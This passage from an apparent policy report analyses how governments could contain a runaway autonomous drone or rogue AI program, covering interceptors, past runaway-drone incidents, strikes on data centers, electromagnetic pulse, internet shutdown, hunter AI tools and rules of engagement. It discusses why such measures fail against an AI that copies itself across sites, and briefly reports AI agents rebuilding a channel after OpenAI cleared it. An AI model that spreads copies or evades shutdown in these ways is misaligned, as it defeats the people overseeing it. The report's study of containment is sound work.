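Defenders can also interfere with satellite navigation, which some autonomous machines need, and this may push a drone off course. Doing so near a city is risky because the defenders may not know where the drone will go instead. Interference also may not work on drones that have other ways of finding their position.

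The remaining weapons damage the machine's body or its electronics. A machine that nobody can jam or recall is harder to contain, which lowers q and favors striking over holding. But these weapons also endanger bystanders more than a jammer does, which raises C and favors holding. Over open country, q probably matters more because C stays small. Over a city, C may be so large that officials should keep following the machine and clear people from its path.

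An autonomous machine can still receive an order to stop, however, and keeping that channel open would give commanders something to try before firing a missile. But an enemy could jam the channel or break into it, and armed forces want autonomous drones partly so that jamming won't stop them. A drone that works well under heavy jamming will also be hard to recall if its software fails. Designers can reduce this conflict, perhaps by having the drone land when it has received no signal for some time, but an enemy could then bring it down with a jammer.

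### Many machines at once

When defenders can't jam a group of drones, they usually have to fire at least one shot at each. People often worry about the price, because defenders can destroy every drone and still lose more money than the attacker. A common Chinese quadcopter costs about $2,000 and a Shahed-136 between $20,000 and $50,000, while the Coyote, a small interceptor the US Army bought to use against drones, costs about $126,500.

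A defender can run out of interceptors before it runs out of money. Between October 18, 2023, and February 7, 2024, one US Army brigade shot down 93 of about 115 drones aimed at eight bases in the Middle East. Pettyjohn and Campbell admire that record but call the threat modest because the attacks were small. They consider the Coyote interceptor the most effective weapon against those attacks, yet the Army bought only 203 of them in 2023. Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* gives a starker example. If a country makes 1,000 missiles a month that hit 95 percent of the time and its enemy flies 5,000 drones a month, about 4,050 drones would get through each month.

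The Modern War Institute argues that a defense without expensive long-range interceptors would cost less but could not stop the weapons most likely to cause a catastrophe. It recommends buying more cheap interceptors and increasing production of all kinds.

The price of an interceptor matters less in a containment crisis than in a long war, because a runaway fleet has a fixed number of machines unless someone is still building and launching more. Routinely spending $500,000 to stop a $2,000 drone is wasteful for an army, but it is worthwhile when the drone would otherwise hit a town. The number of interceptors within reach that day matters more. The Army's planned counter-drone batteries would each have 15 to 20 Coyote launchers with four interceptors apiece, or 60 to 80 shots before reloading.

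They would also have to be in the right place. CBO estimates that it would cost $74 million to equip one base, five miles on each side, with radars, jammers and interceptors, and that a large enough attack could still overwhelm it. A database that CBO cites lists 824 American military installations. Equipping all of them at that price would cost about $61 billion, and most towns would still be outside the protected area. A faulty fleet has no particular reason to go near an air base. (Who may fire at drones inside the United States is also in dispute.)

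Soldiers need time as well as ammunition to stop a drone. The brigade's soldiers had between 30 seconds and two minutes to detect, identify and fire on each one, all by hand. On October 18, two drones approached the al-Tanf garrison in Syria. The defenders' procedures required them to identify the first by sight before firing. This took too long, and the drone hit the base. They acted faster against the second and destroyed it.

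This supports the claim that human deliberation can be too slow, at least against a small drone close to its target. Pettyjohn and Campbell want AI to speed up the identification of threats, which is sensible against an enemy's drones. But if the crisis began with a fault in a country's own military AI, its commanders would want to know that the defensive system didn't share the fault before letting it decide what to shoot.

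### Four machines that got loose

American forces have had to decide whether to fire on their own machines at least four times. None of these machines was an advanced AI or tried to avoid capture, so the cases are weak evidence about a system that resists. They are much better evidence about what happens when commanders have to weigh a weapon, a flight path and the risk to people below.

#### The Hellcat, 1956

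On August 16, 1956, the US Navy launched a pilotless F6F-5K Hellcat from Point Mugu on the California coast. The Navy had converted the Second World War fighter into a target for missile tests. After launch, it stopped responding to its controllers and turned toward Los Angeles.

Two Air Force F-89D Scorpion jets went after the drone. Their only weapons were unguided rockets meant for firing in large numbers at formations of Soviet bombers. According to The X-Hunters, two enthusiasts who search for old crash sites, the crews first tried to attack with their automatic firing system while turning with the drone, but a design fault stopped the rockets from firing. The crews then aimed by hand, in aircraft whose gun sights had been removed a month earlier, and missed with every rocket.

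The figure of 208 rockets is probably right. Peter Merlin, co-founder of the X-Hunters, gives it in an account published by the U.S. Naval Institute, and the Los Angeles Times' *‘Battle of Palmdale’* quotes a 1956 headline with the same number. It also matches what the two jets could carry, since each had two pods of 52 rockets.

The rockets burned more than 450 acres of brush and set fire to oil sumps, and the flames threatened an explosives plant. Five hundred firefighters took two days to bring the fires under control. In Palmdale, fragments went through two homes, and a rocket exploded in front of a car carrying a teenager and his mother. Nobody was hurt. The Hellcat ran out of fuel, cut some power lines and crashed in the desert east of Palmdale Airport.

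The Air Force's attempt to stop the drone did far more damage than the drone did. The attempt may still have been justified, because the Hellcat had turned toward Los Angeles twice and nobody could have known where its fuel would run out. But the crews kept firing after their first rockets had missed and started fires, even though the rockets had a poor chance of hitting the drone and were almost certain to hit something else. A modern guided missile would have been much more likely to succeed, perhaps with one shot.

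#### The Reaper, 2009

In September 2009, an American F-15E from Bagram Airfield hit a runaway Reaper drone over Afghanistan with a Sidewinder, a short-range missile. Smithsonian magazine called this the first time a human pilot had to shoot down an errant drone.

Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing a New York Times report about leaked Pentagon documents, says that the missile knocked out the Reaper's engine, and that the drone's controller, who had regained control at the last minute, then deliberately steered it into a mountainside. The U.S. Air Force announcement doesn't mention this. If the account is right, "shot down" is not quite accurate, because the missile disabled the drone but its own operator destroyed it.

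It is unclear whether the link would have returned in time without the missile. Waiting a little longer might have saved the aircraft for study, but firing was still a good decision because the Reaper was armed and almost at the border.

#### The Fire Scout, 2010

On August 2, 2010, the Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, a pilotless helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight in Maryland. The Navy had programmed it to return to base if it lost contact, but it flew northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington. Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* reports that it covered about 23 miles in 20 minutes. It came no closer than about 40 miles to the capital, despite the article's title.

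Admiral James Winnefeld, who led the joint US-Canadian air defense command NORAD, was watching from its operations center, according to the Press Herald. He and his staff debated whether to let the helicopter run out of fuel and hope it crashed in a farmer's field, or to shoot it down, which he didn't want to do over a populated area. NORAD was about to launch F-16 fighters when the Navy regained control, although Winnefeld said the military was "not close" to firing, AFP's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010) reports.

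The operator restored the link simply by switching to another ground control station, FlightGlobal reports. A jammer aimed at the helicopter could have blocked that link. The Navy then found the software fault that had let the helicopter ignore its instructions, restricted how its other Fire Scouts could fly and wrote a fix. The incident closely fits the argument for keeping a machine intact, because the fault was in software that other aircraft might share and the Navy recovered the aircraft that had shown it.

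#### The surveillance balloon, 2015

The Army's JLENS program used tethered balloons carrying radar to watch for cruise missiles. On October 28, 2015, one broke loose from Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. It was about 240 feet long and weighed 7,000 pounds. AIN (2015) reported that it drifted for about four hours and 160 miles, rising to around 16,000 feet. Two F-16s followed it, and officials diverted airliners.

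Those fighters were armed, but a NORAD spokesman said the pilots never considered shooting the balloon down (Schogol, 2015, *Runaway Army blimp goes down in Pennsylvania*). The balloon came down in trees in rural Pennsylvania without hurting anyone on the ground. While it was still adrift, though, the thousands of feet of cable it was dragging damaged power lines and cut off electricity to 35,000 people.

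NORAD's decision not to shoot the balloon down early was probably right, even in hindsight. Shooting it down might have prevented the blackout, but it could have dropped the balloon and its cable on somebody's house. Nobody knew in advance that the power lines would be hit, and a temporary blackout in the countryside was a small loss compared with a death.

The balloon also survived for study, and NORAD said crews recovered all of it. Investigators found that an air-pressure sensor stopped working, the balloon lost pressure and swung sideways to the wind, and gusts of up to 69 miles an hour bent its tail fins until the strain broke the tether. On the day of the escape, officials had doubted that weather was a major cause.

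An automatic device should then have deflated the balloon within two miles. The Los Angeles Times' *Missing batteries among issues that caused Army's runaway blimp in 2015* (2016) reports that it didn't because nobody had installed the backup batteries. Gruetzemacher recommends this kind of automatic cutoff for accidents, and a working one would have ended this accident before the balloon reached Pennsylvania. Someone has to check that such devices will work, because if they fail, commanders will again have to decide whether to use missiles.

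### How the place and the people decided it

Firing clearly helped only in the Reaper case, where the drone was over mountains, the pilot had a guided missile and the border set a real deadline. Waiting was enough for the Fire Scout and the balloon, and would have been enough for the Hellcat. Four cases are too few to establish a rate, and luck affected at least one, since the Hellcat crossed several towns before its engine stopped over empty desert.

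The Reaper was also the only one of the four known to be carrying weapons. An unarmed aircraft that runs out of fuel may kill people on the ground, but shooting it down over a city could do the same, so a commander has little reason to fire unless it is heading somewhere a crash would be especially dangerous, such as a crowded stadium or a chemical plant. An armed aircraft can do far more harm than its crash would, so firing over a populated area may be the lesser evil.

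A machine's direction matters as much as its location. The Chinese balloon of 2023 was drifting toward the sea, but the Fire Scout was flying toward Washington, so every minute of waiting would have made a shot more dangerous. At the speed it had held for 20 minutes, it would have reached the city in about another 35 minutes. Commanders who wanted to shoot it down over farmland would have had to decide well before then, while the Navy still had a good chance of restoring the link.

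The choice is hard because a target may pass the safest place to fire on it before anyone knows that firing is necessary. Predicting the target's path helps, but the Hellcat kept changing direction. It headed for the thinly populated western end of the Antelope Valley, where a shot would have been safer, then turned back toward Los Angeles.

Sending fighters early makes the choice easier, because they can follow a machine without attacking it. The F-16s that followed the balloon in 2015 were sent to monitor it. In 2010 the fighters were still on the ground when the Fire Scout turned back. If it had kept going, they would have needed part of those 35 minutes to reach it, and by then there might have been no empty land left to bring it down on.

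## Attacks on data centers and networks

A runaway program can't be isolated before an attack the way a drone can, because it may be running in several buildings at once, on machines it shares with the software of many unrelated customers. A fighter pilot can follow a runaway drone until it is over empty land and then end the danger with one good shot.

### What a strike on software destroys

A trained model's weights are ordinary computer files. Developers keep backups of them, and cloud companies load copies onto machines in several data centers to serve their users. If a developer has released the weights to the public, strangers anywhere may hold copies too, and no military attack could destroy them all. Somani and colleagues point out that people can run and modify publicly released models with little oversight, which makes a loss of control harder to detect.

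A stored copy of the system is harmless until someone runs it, so a backup on the developer's disk does not mean that a strike has failed. During a crisis, the copies that matter are those already running and any that someone might start, by accident or on purpose.

Besides its weights, a running AI agent also has instructions, a record of what it has done so far, and access to outside services. If a bad instruction caused the trouble, destroying the machine may destroy the instruction, and a fresh copy of the same model will probably behave normally, but if the cause is in the weights, a fresh copy may do the same thing again. The agents behind the Hugging Face attack rebuilt their message board after OpenAI cleared the first one, probably because the cause was in their weights, and bombing the server would have achieved no more than clearing the board did.

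The earlier comparison of striking and holding used s for the chance that a strike stops the system. Suppose a program is running at n sites, and an attack on any one site has a chance r of stopping the copies there. Let k be the chance that officials know about every site. If the attacks succeed or fail independently of one another, then

s = k × rⁿ.

With k at 0.8 and r at 0.95, a strike on a program running at a single site stops it 76 percent of the time. With ten sites the figure is about 48 percent, and with fifty it is about 6 percent. The real figures would probably fall faster, because officials are less likely to know about every site when there are more.

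The formula counts anything short of complete success as failure. This undervalues partial success when the harm depends on how many copies are running. If a program were flooding a hospital's phone lines with calls, destroying nine-tenths of its machines would help a lot. But the formula is about right for a program that could do all its damage from one machine.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

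The best evidence about what weapons do to commercial data centers comes from the 2026 war in which the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Early on March 1, Iranian drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Another drone landed close enough to a third AWS site, in Bahrain, to damage it. 404 Media reported that about 60 services were down and that Amazon at first said only that "objects" had hit a data center and caused sparks and fire. Amazon confirmed the drone strikes the following evening, according to Fortune (2026).

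Amazon groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into availability zones, which are supposed to back one another up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the zones protect customers against a local failure such as a fire or power cut, but that customers are responsible for backups farther away. The strikes left two of the Emirati region's three zones "significantly impaired", in Amazon's words (quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*). Customers who had planned for the loss of only one zone were unprepared.

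People far from the buildings felt the effects. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* lists banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery among the disrupted services. A government that bombed a data center to stop an AI program would probably cause similar disruption, since commercial data centers rarely serve a single customer. (Whether such a building is a lawful target is a separate question.)

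Amazon warned from the start that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). On April 30, the company said that restoring the Emirati cloud region would take several months. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that by then Amazon had suspended billing there and listed 37 services as disrupted. In Bahrain, damage to a second zone in April took the whole region offline.

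On September 15, Amazon acknowledged that it had permanently lost any data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one particular Emirati zone, though it was still working on the other two, as Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports. The damage in Bahrain exceeded what the company had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). In late October, almost eight months after the first strikes, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) still described Bahrain and parts of the Emirates as out of service. Amazon has promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

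A single strike would probably have caused less than eight months of disruption. The fighting continued, Bahrain suffered more damage before Amazon had repaired the initial damage, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz delayed data center construction in the region. But even one of the world's richest companies clearly needs months to replace wrecked buildings.

The software recovered much faster. After the first damage in Bahrain, Amazon advised customers to move to other regions, and most did so before the second zone failed, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* reports that the ride-hailing company Careem moved its services overnight and announced the next day that they were fully restored. That account is secondhand, but it fits the general pattern that customers with a copy elsewhere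 could start again, while those whose only copy was at a damaged site lost it.

The same pattern would hold for a runaway program. The strike might well have ended a program that existed only in the building the drones hit, but it would not have affected a copy already running in another country. Investigators would have lost any logs stored only at the damaged site, and Amazon's failure to recover its customers' data after months of trying suggests that such a loss could be permanent. Yet a strike does not reliably delete what is stored at a site, since Amazon still hoped in September to recover resources from a zone that had been out of action since March.

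The Gulf strikes are weak evidence about whether weapons can stop an AI that can move. No one has shown that Iran was trying to stop a particular program or that any program was trying to avoid being stopped. People moved the software with Amazon's help, and in Bahrain they had weeks to do it. The US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, but it has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations. Outsiders therefore don't know whether the strikes interrupted even an AI service that wasn't trying to escape.

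Attacks also change how owners build. EnterpriseAM reports that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has mostly continued, but that the Emirates may spread a planned five-gigawatt campus across the country. They are also considering underground data centers, according to *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* in Tom's Hardware. If other owners do the same, attackers will need to hit more sites, and each will be harder to damage.

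### Electromagnetic pulse

Some people who accept that one missile would not be enough suggest attacking electronics over whole continents. RAND scientist Michael Vermeer (2025) assesses this idea and two others in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He assumes that an AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. He considers only measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with global reach.

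That choice leaves out the most familiar measures. Vermeer excludes cutting power to particular data centers because it is local. After a brief look, he also sets aside physical strikes on power and computing sites because they would be hard to scale up worldwide. His paper is therefore no evidence against striking a single known building. Gruetzemacher was one of the paper's two peer reviewers, so their agreement about drastic measures is slightly weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

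A nuclear explosion in space can send a pulse of energy toward the ground. The pulse creates voltages in wires and other conductors, which can disrupt or burn out the electronics connected to them. The usual benchmark for the strongest field is 50,000 volts per meter, or 500 volts across a one-centimeter conductor, which could be enough to ruin small components.

One burst could affect more than a million square kilometers, but most of that area would receive less than half the peak field. Fields above three-quarters of the peak would cover about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 bursts. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

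He took these areas from a chart in a 2010 technical report, so they are approximate. But even if his estimate of the number of weapons is five times too high, it would still take 10 to 20 for a country the size of the United States.

Buildings weaken the pulse. A building with metal siding and no windows would reduce the field inside to a tenth, so the same one-centimeter conductor would pick up about 50 volts instead of 500. Masonry and concrete give less protection, but still a significant amount. Vermeer thinks buildings that house large computing facilities may provide particularly good shielding. Surge protection also helps, but its quality varies so much between devices that nobody could predict the overall damage without setting off a real pulse.

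A leader who ordered this could therefore badly damage the electricity supply without being sure of damaging the AI's computers. Losing power might hinder the AI, but it would also hinder hospitals, water plants and the people fighting the AI. Vermeer says leaders would have to know that the pulse would hurt the AI's ability to threaten people more than it hurt people's ability to respond. Probably no one could know that in the middle of a crisis.

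The greatest danger is retaliation. Other governments would see an American nuclear attack disabling their infrastructure, and without credible warning they could not tell it from the start of a nuclear war. Explaining the plan in advance might reduce that risk, but it would take time and cooperation, and the main attraction of the pulse is that one country could use it quickly and alone.

Vermeer concludes that an electromagnetic pulse may not be viable. If officials can identify where the AI is running, he thinks they would probably do better to take a narrower measure, such as cutting power to a group of data centers or a region. If they can't, they would need a global pulse, which is the least likely to meet his conditions. He allows for using a pulse that would work if humanity's survival is at stake and everything else has failed.

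### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would aim to stop copies of the AI from spreading further or coordinating with one another. In this report's terms, that is containment rather than destruction, because every existing copy would survive.

Vermeer looks at disrupting the systems that direct internet traffic, disrupting the system that matches domain names to addresses, and physically disconnecting the networks. He considers the first two technically very difficult but perhaps feasible for a time. For either one, the United States would somehow have to control all the organizations involved at once, and many of those that route traffic are abroad. Both also rely on the AI needing the same conveniences as human users, which he thinks may be unrealistic for a very capable AI.

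Vermeer calls a complete physical disconnection of the internet impossible on any useful timescale. It would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and nearly unanimous agreement among governments. A partial disconnection would probably slow traffic without stopping it, because engineers built the internet to keep working when parts of it fail.

The harm would begin immediately, because banks, emergency services, traffic control, industrial plants and the armed forces all depend on the internet. Officials would still have to find and remove the AI afterward, without the network they would normally use to organize the search. Gruetzemacher's rule that containment must last until neutralization is complete would be especially hard to follow, because the measure containing the AI would also slow the search for it.

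Disconnecting a smaller network is much easier to justify. A hospital group can isolate its own computers without permission from other countries and can keep using telephones. Vermeer did not assess local disconnection, so his doubts about a worldwide shutdown should not discourage planning for local ones. He says that if global measures fail, governments will have to rely on rapid local, regional and national responses, and that these would work better if coordinated in advance.

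### AI tools that hunt another AI

The last of Vermeer's options is to release software against the AI. He describes two kinds, neither of which exists. Digital vermin, which he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would spread from machine to machine and use up computing power, leaving less for the AI. Hunter/killer AI would look for the AI on each machine and remove it.

Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, but he stresses that they are highly speculative. Their great advantage is that they could remove one program and leave the rest of the machine working, which would spare the hospitals and banks that share the network. If they worked everywhere, they would also come closer to neutralization than anything else he considers.

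But a hunter would need advanced hacking skills and enough independence to compete with an adaptable opponent, while remaining under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may conflict. If the hunter has to wait for permission, it may lose to an opponent that doesn't, but letting it act without ever waiting could cause a second containment crisis. A built-in off switch would help people regain control, although the opponent might find and use it.

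The defenders might have one lasting advantage. The runaway AI would probably have to seize computing power from machines whose owners were resisting, while the defenders could give their hunter AI whole data centers. Vermeer thinks this could make up for the limits people placed on the hunter.

That possibility is a reason not to bomb data centers early. A government that destroyed many of them, or damaged the grid that powers them, could lose the computers its own defenses would run on. Vermeer raises a similar worry about electromagnetic pulse. His example of a layered strategy also starts with the least destructive measure, AI tools, followed by an internet shutdown and finally a nuclear pulse.

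He concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, and he emphasizes preventing that situation. The paper is explicitly preliminary and lists physical strikes on infrastructure as a subject for further study, so it does not settle what such strikes could do. But it does put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a weapon for this purpose exists.

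### How long destroyed hardware delays a program

Governments might also attack computing hardware to slow down a rival before it has built anything dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and such attacks are one of the threats behind it. In a published model of these attacks on the United States and China, the delay is roughly one to five years, but never more than three if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence.

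The delay is short because new hardware keeps arriving. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing hardware and its stock doubles every year. An attack destroys 90 units, but deliveries continue on schedule. After one year the country has 110 units instead of 200. After three years it has 710 instead of 800, which puts it about two months behind. The published model is more elaborate, but new hardware has the same effect in it.

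The model starts from a forecast of how much computing power each country will have. It assumes that better software also speeds up AI development, and that researchers discover better software faster when they have more computing power for experiments. It then compares development with and without an attack, varying how much hardware is lost, whether chip production suffers too, and whether the attacks continue. Repeated attacks cause longer delays but would amount to a long war between nuclear powers.

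The length of the delay also depends heavily on two other assumptions. The first is that the attacked country keeps racing and pays to replace its hardware on the original schedule, even if private investors become afraid to invest. If it slowed down, the delay would be longer. The second is that the attacked government can take over nine-tenths of the country's surviving computing power and give it to the leading developer. This nearly cancels the delay from some large attacks, and after a small one the leading developer could have more computing power than before.

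These estimates concern technology that nobody has built, and they depend heavily on how quickly AI comes to improve itself. The figure of one to five years is best read as a rough argument that bombing cannot hold back a determined great power forever.

An estimate of how long bombing would delay a state's AI program doesn't show how long it would stop a system that is already running. Losing most of its computers would slow a program's work on future models, but a finished model needs far less computing power to run than its developers needed to train it. An attack that destroyed 90 percent of a country's hardware could delay the next model by a year and leave the dangerous one running on part of the remaining 10 percent. Destroying one small data center would make no difference to a national program, but it could end a crisis if the only running copy was inside.

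The value of delay also differs between the two cases. Delaying a rival's program by a year could give governments time to negotiate or researchers time to make AI safer, but in a containment crisis the immediate need is to stop a system that may be doing harm every hour.

### Cutting power or access instead

Data center operators can often stop a program without a weapon. The table compares their options with a strike. Its entries are inferences from how each measure works and, for the strike, from the damage in the Gulf.

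| | Cutting network access | Cutting power | Armed strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program at the site | Keeps running but cannot reach outside | Stops | Stops if the damage is severe enough |
| Stored weights and logs | Survive | Mostly survive, though records held only in working memory vanish | May be lost permanently |
| Copies elsewhere | Keep running | Keep running | Keep running |
| Danger to people | Loss of services | Loss of services, over a wider area if a utility cuts the supply | Loss of services, and death or injury near the site |
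| Time needed to undo it | Minutes or hours | Hours or days | Months, if it is possible at all |

None of the three measures affects copies elsewhere, so the usual objection to bombing software also applies to disconnecting it. But operators have an advantage when there are many copies. A cloud company may be able to suspend one customer's account at all its sites with a single instruction, while an air force would need to hit every building. The company can also do this without cutting off its other customers.

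In the earlier comparison, a strike made sense only if the extra protection it gave, pL(s − q), exceeded the harm it did and the knowledge it destroyed, C + V. When an operator is able and willing to act, q is probably about as high as s, so pL(s − q) is close to zero, while C + V includes the technicians' lives and the evidence in the building. Officials therefore have no reason to bomb a data center that its own staff can switch off, even if the system is very dangerous.

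Supporters of a strike can answer that operators make mistakes, as OpenAI did when it overlooked one version of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack. A company may also hesitate to switch off a profitable service, or lose control of the equipment it would use to do so. These are serious problems, but a strike would not have helped OpenAI find a version it did not know was running, and most of the problems can be addressed with less force. Officials can send engineers to the site or ask the electricity company to disconnect it.

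The case for a strike is strongest when officials know where every dangerous copy is and nobody at the site will switch them off. Courts and police could eventually force a domestic company to comply, so an operator that can keep refusing is more likely to be in another country, protected by its government. A strike on its data center would also be an attack on that country's territory.

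## Rules of engagement and the law on firing at machines

An attack on a data center abroad raises the hardest legal questions, but soldiers who fire at any machine, including one of their own, act under rules of engagement written before the crisis. The main American rules date from 2005, and players in the RAND exercise asked for new ones to cover novel threats.

### What the American rules allow

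The Department of Defense (2023) released the US Standing Rules of Engagement, with the secret passages removed, in response to a public records request. According to *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for military lawyers, the rules were still current 15 years after they took effect.

The rules of engagement govern American operations abroad and the air and sea defense of the United States. They generally let a commander use any lawful weapon that nobody has restricted. Soldiers on land at home follow separate rules, under which a commander needs the defense secretary's approval for any weapon not already allowed. A pilot chasing a runaway drone over Ohio would therefore have more freedom in choosing weapons than soldiers outside an Ohio data center.

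The table gives the main terms as the unclassified text defines them. The last column is an inference about how each would apply in a containment crisis.

| Term | Meaning under the US rules | Difficulty with a runaway machine |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile act | An attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other designated people or property | A crash or a stray shot can look like an attack |
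| Hostile intent | The threat of imminent use of force against any of them | The machine may intend nothing, and its owner may intend no harm |
| Imminent | Judged on all the facts known at the time; not necessarily immediate | If the software is faulty, past behavior is a poor guide |
| Necessity | Exists once there is a hostile act or hostile intent, and lasts only while it continues | A machine that has gone quiet may start again |
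| Proportionality | Enough force to respond decisively, but no more than the threat requires | Stopping one machine may leave others with the same fault |

A unit commander always has the right and duty to defend the unit. Superiors can restrict the force a commander uses to accomplish a mission, but not the force the unit needs to defend itself. In self-defense, proportionality means comparing the response with the threat. The law of armed conflict has a different rule of the same name, which protects civilians.

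When time permits, American forces should warn whoever is threatening them and give them a chance to stop. A human pilot can heed a warning, so silence afterward is some evidence of hostility. But a drone with a broken antenna can't respond whether or not it is hostile, so its silence is not evidence of hostility.

Positive identification is a separate check that the target is what the shooter believes it to be. A card issued to American troops in Iraq in 2003 defined it as reasonable certainty that they were firing at a legitimate military target. For objects in the air, the standing rules call for identification by any available means, including radio calls, flight plans and electronic signals. They also call for a pilot to inspect the object visually when feasible.

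Before firing on an airborne object in self-defense, commanders should also consider whether it is in distress, unmanned or derelict (controlled by nobody). For derelict objects, the rules refer commanders to a separate instruction on hijackings and on destroying such objects. The rules evidently treat an aircraft that nobody controls as a different problem from an enemy, even if it becomes just as dangerous.

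### Hostile intent without a commander

A runaway machine may have no commander whose intentions anyone could discover. Forces deciding whether to fire can either judge the machine by its behavior and capability, regardless of intent, or ask what the people who sent it meant to do.

The American definition focuses mostly on behavior. It refers to a threat, which commanders are to assess from intelligence, political and military circumstances, and what the technology can do. No list of actions is decisive in every case. A drone carrying explosives toward a barracks therefore seems to qualify whether an enemy or a software fault sent it there. Capability also helps to show who is in danger. *AWS, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020) gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys enemy radars on its own. A Harpy approaching an air-defense battery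 is a much clearer threat than one crossing farmland.

Recent American policy on drones near bases goes further in this direction. Guidance that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in December 2025 counts unauthorized surveillance of a designated facility as a threat, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. A lost drone with a camera could meet that standard even if nobody meant to spy. The guidance also ended a rule that limited commanders to acting against drones inside the base's fence line.

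Judging by behavior can lead soldiers to see threats everywhere. Gaston (2017) quotes an investigator who believed that the way American troops applied the concepts of self-defense and hostile intent was one of the main causes of civilian casualties in Afghanistan in 2011 and 2012. But Gaston also found that the narrower approach of most European countries can leave soldiers unable to respond to ambiguous threats, including threats to the civilians they are protecting.

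A broad reading of hostile intent is easier to justify when the target is an empty machine than when it is a person. Shooting down an empty drone by mistake mostly destroys someone's property, which is far less serious than shooting an innocent farmer because he seemed to be burying a bomb. This holds only if the shooter is sure that nobody is aboard and that the wreckage will not hit anyone.

Asking what the sender intended would give a clear answer in some cases. The Russian drone that attacked the gas station in Zaporizhzhia had no link to an operator, but the people who launched it meant it to attack. A Ukrainian drone that jamming has pushed into Latvia has a friendly sender, but it is still dangerous if armed, and in the first minutes nobody may know who sent it. The sender may also have lost any influence over what happens. *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of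 Force* (Buchan, 2026) describes how a third party could alter the appearance of a civilian object so that another state's AI mistook it for a military installation and attacked it.

A commander should decide whether to stop a machine based on its behavior, because the people in its path are in the same danger whatever its owner intended. The owner's intent should weigh heavily in any decision to go further, such as attacking the base a drone came from. If the drone strayed by accident, shooting it down ends the danger, and bombing its airfield as well would punish people for the accident.

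### What the crews saw

Judging by behavior works only if people observe the behavior correctly. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people aboard.

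The crew believed the aircraft's behavior was hostile. Operators reported that it was descending and speeding up as it approached. One had picked up a signal associated with Iranian F-14s, and the aircraft did not answer repeated warnings. The captain also knew that an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before and killed 37 sailors. He decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of a possible threat.

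The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code. The military signal probably came from another aircraft, still on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Most of the warnings went out on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive. The investigators thought that stress and a fixed expectation of attack had led the crew to misread their own data, but found that the captain had acted prudently on what his crew told him. The displays made the crew's task harder because they did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work it out from successive readings.

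On March 23, 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had misclassified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The jet's identification equipment was probably not working, so it sent no signal to correct the mistake. The battery crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

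A British inquiry found that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement then in force. But the computer's criteria for recognizing such missiles were too broad, and the Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. On April 2, another Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down over Iraq, killing the pilot.

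A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, even a very low rate of false alarms could produce more Patriot errors than hits. The board found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which Iraq did not launch.

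The same arithmetic applies to runaway machines, which are rare compared with ordinary aircraft and software. Suppose a monitoring system correctly flags 99 percent of runaway drones and wrongly flags one normal drone in a thousand. If one drone in 10,000 is a runaway, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false. A commander would therefore need a second source before firing on a flagged drone, preferably a pilot who could look at it.

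The two cases don't support a simple rule about whether to trust people or computers, because the *Vincennes* crew would have done better to believe their system and the Patriot crews would have done better to doubt theirs. In both cases, the people who fired thought their target carried no one, or at most two enemy airmen. Positive identification of a machine therefore has to include confirming that it is uncrewed. This applies even after a report that a drone is out of control, because the next radar contact may be a different aircraft.

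### When a data center is a lawful target

In an armed conflict, an attacker may aim only at military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object that doesn't meet both conditions is a civilian object.

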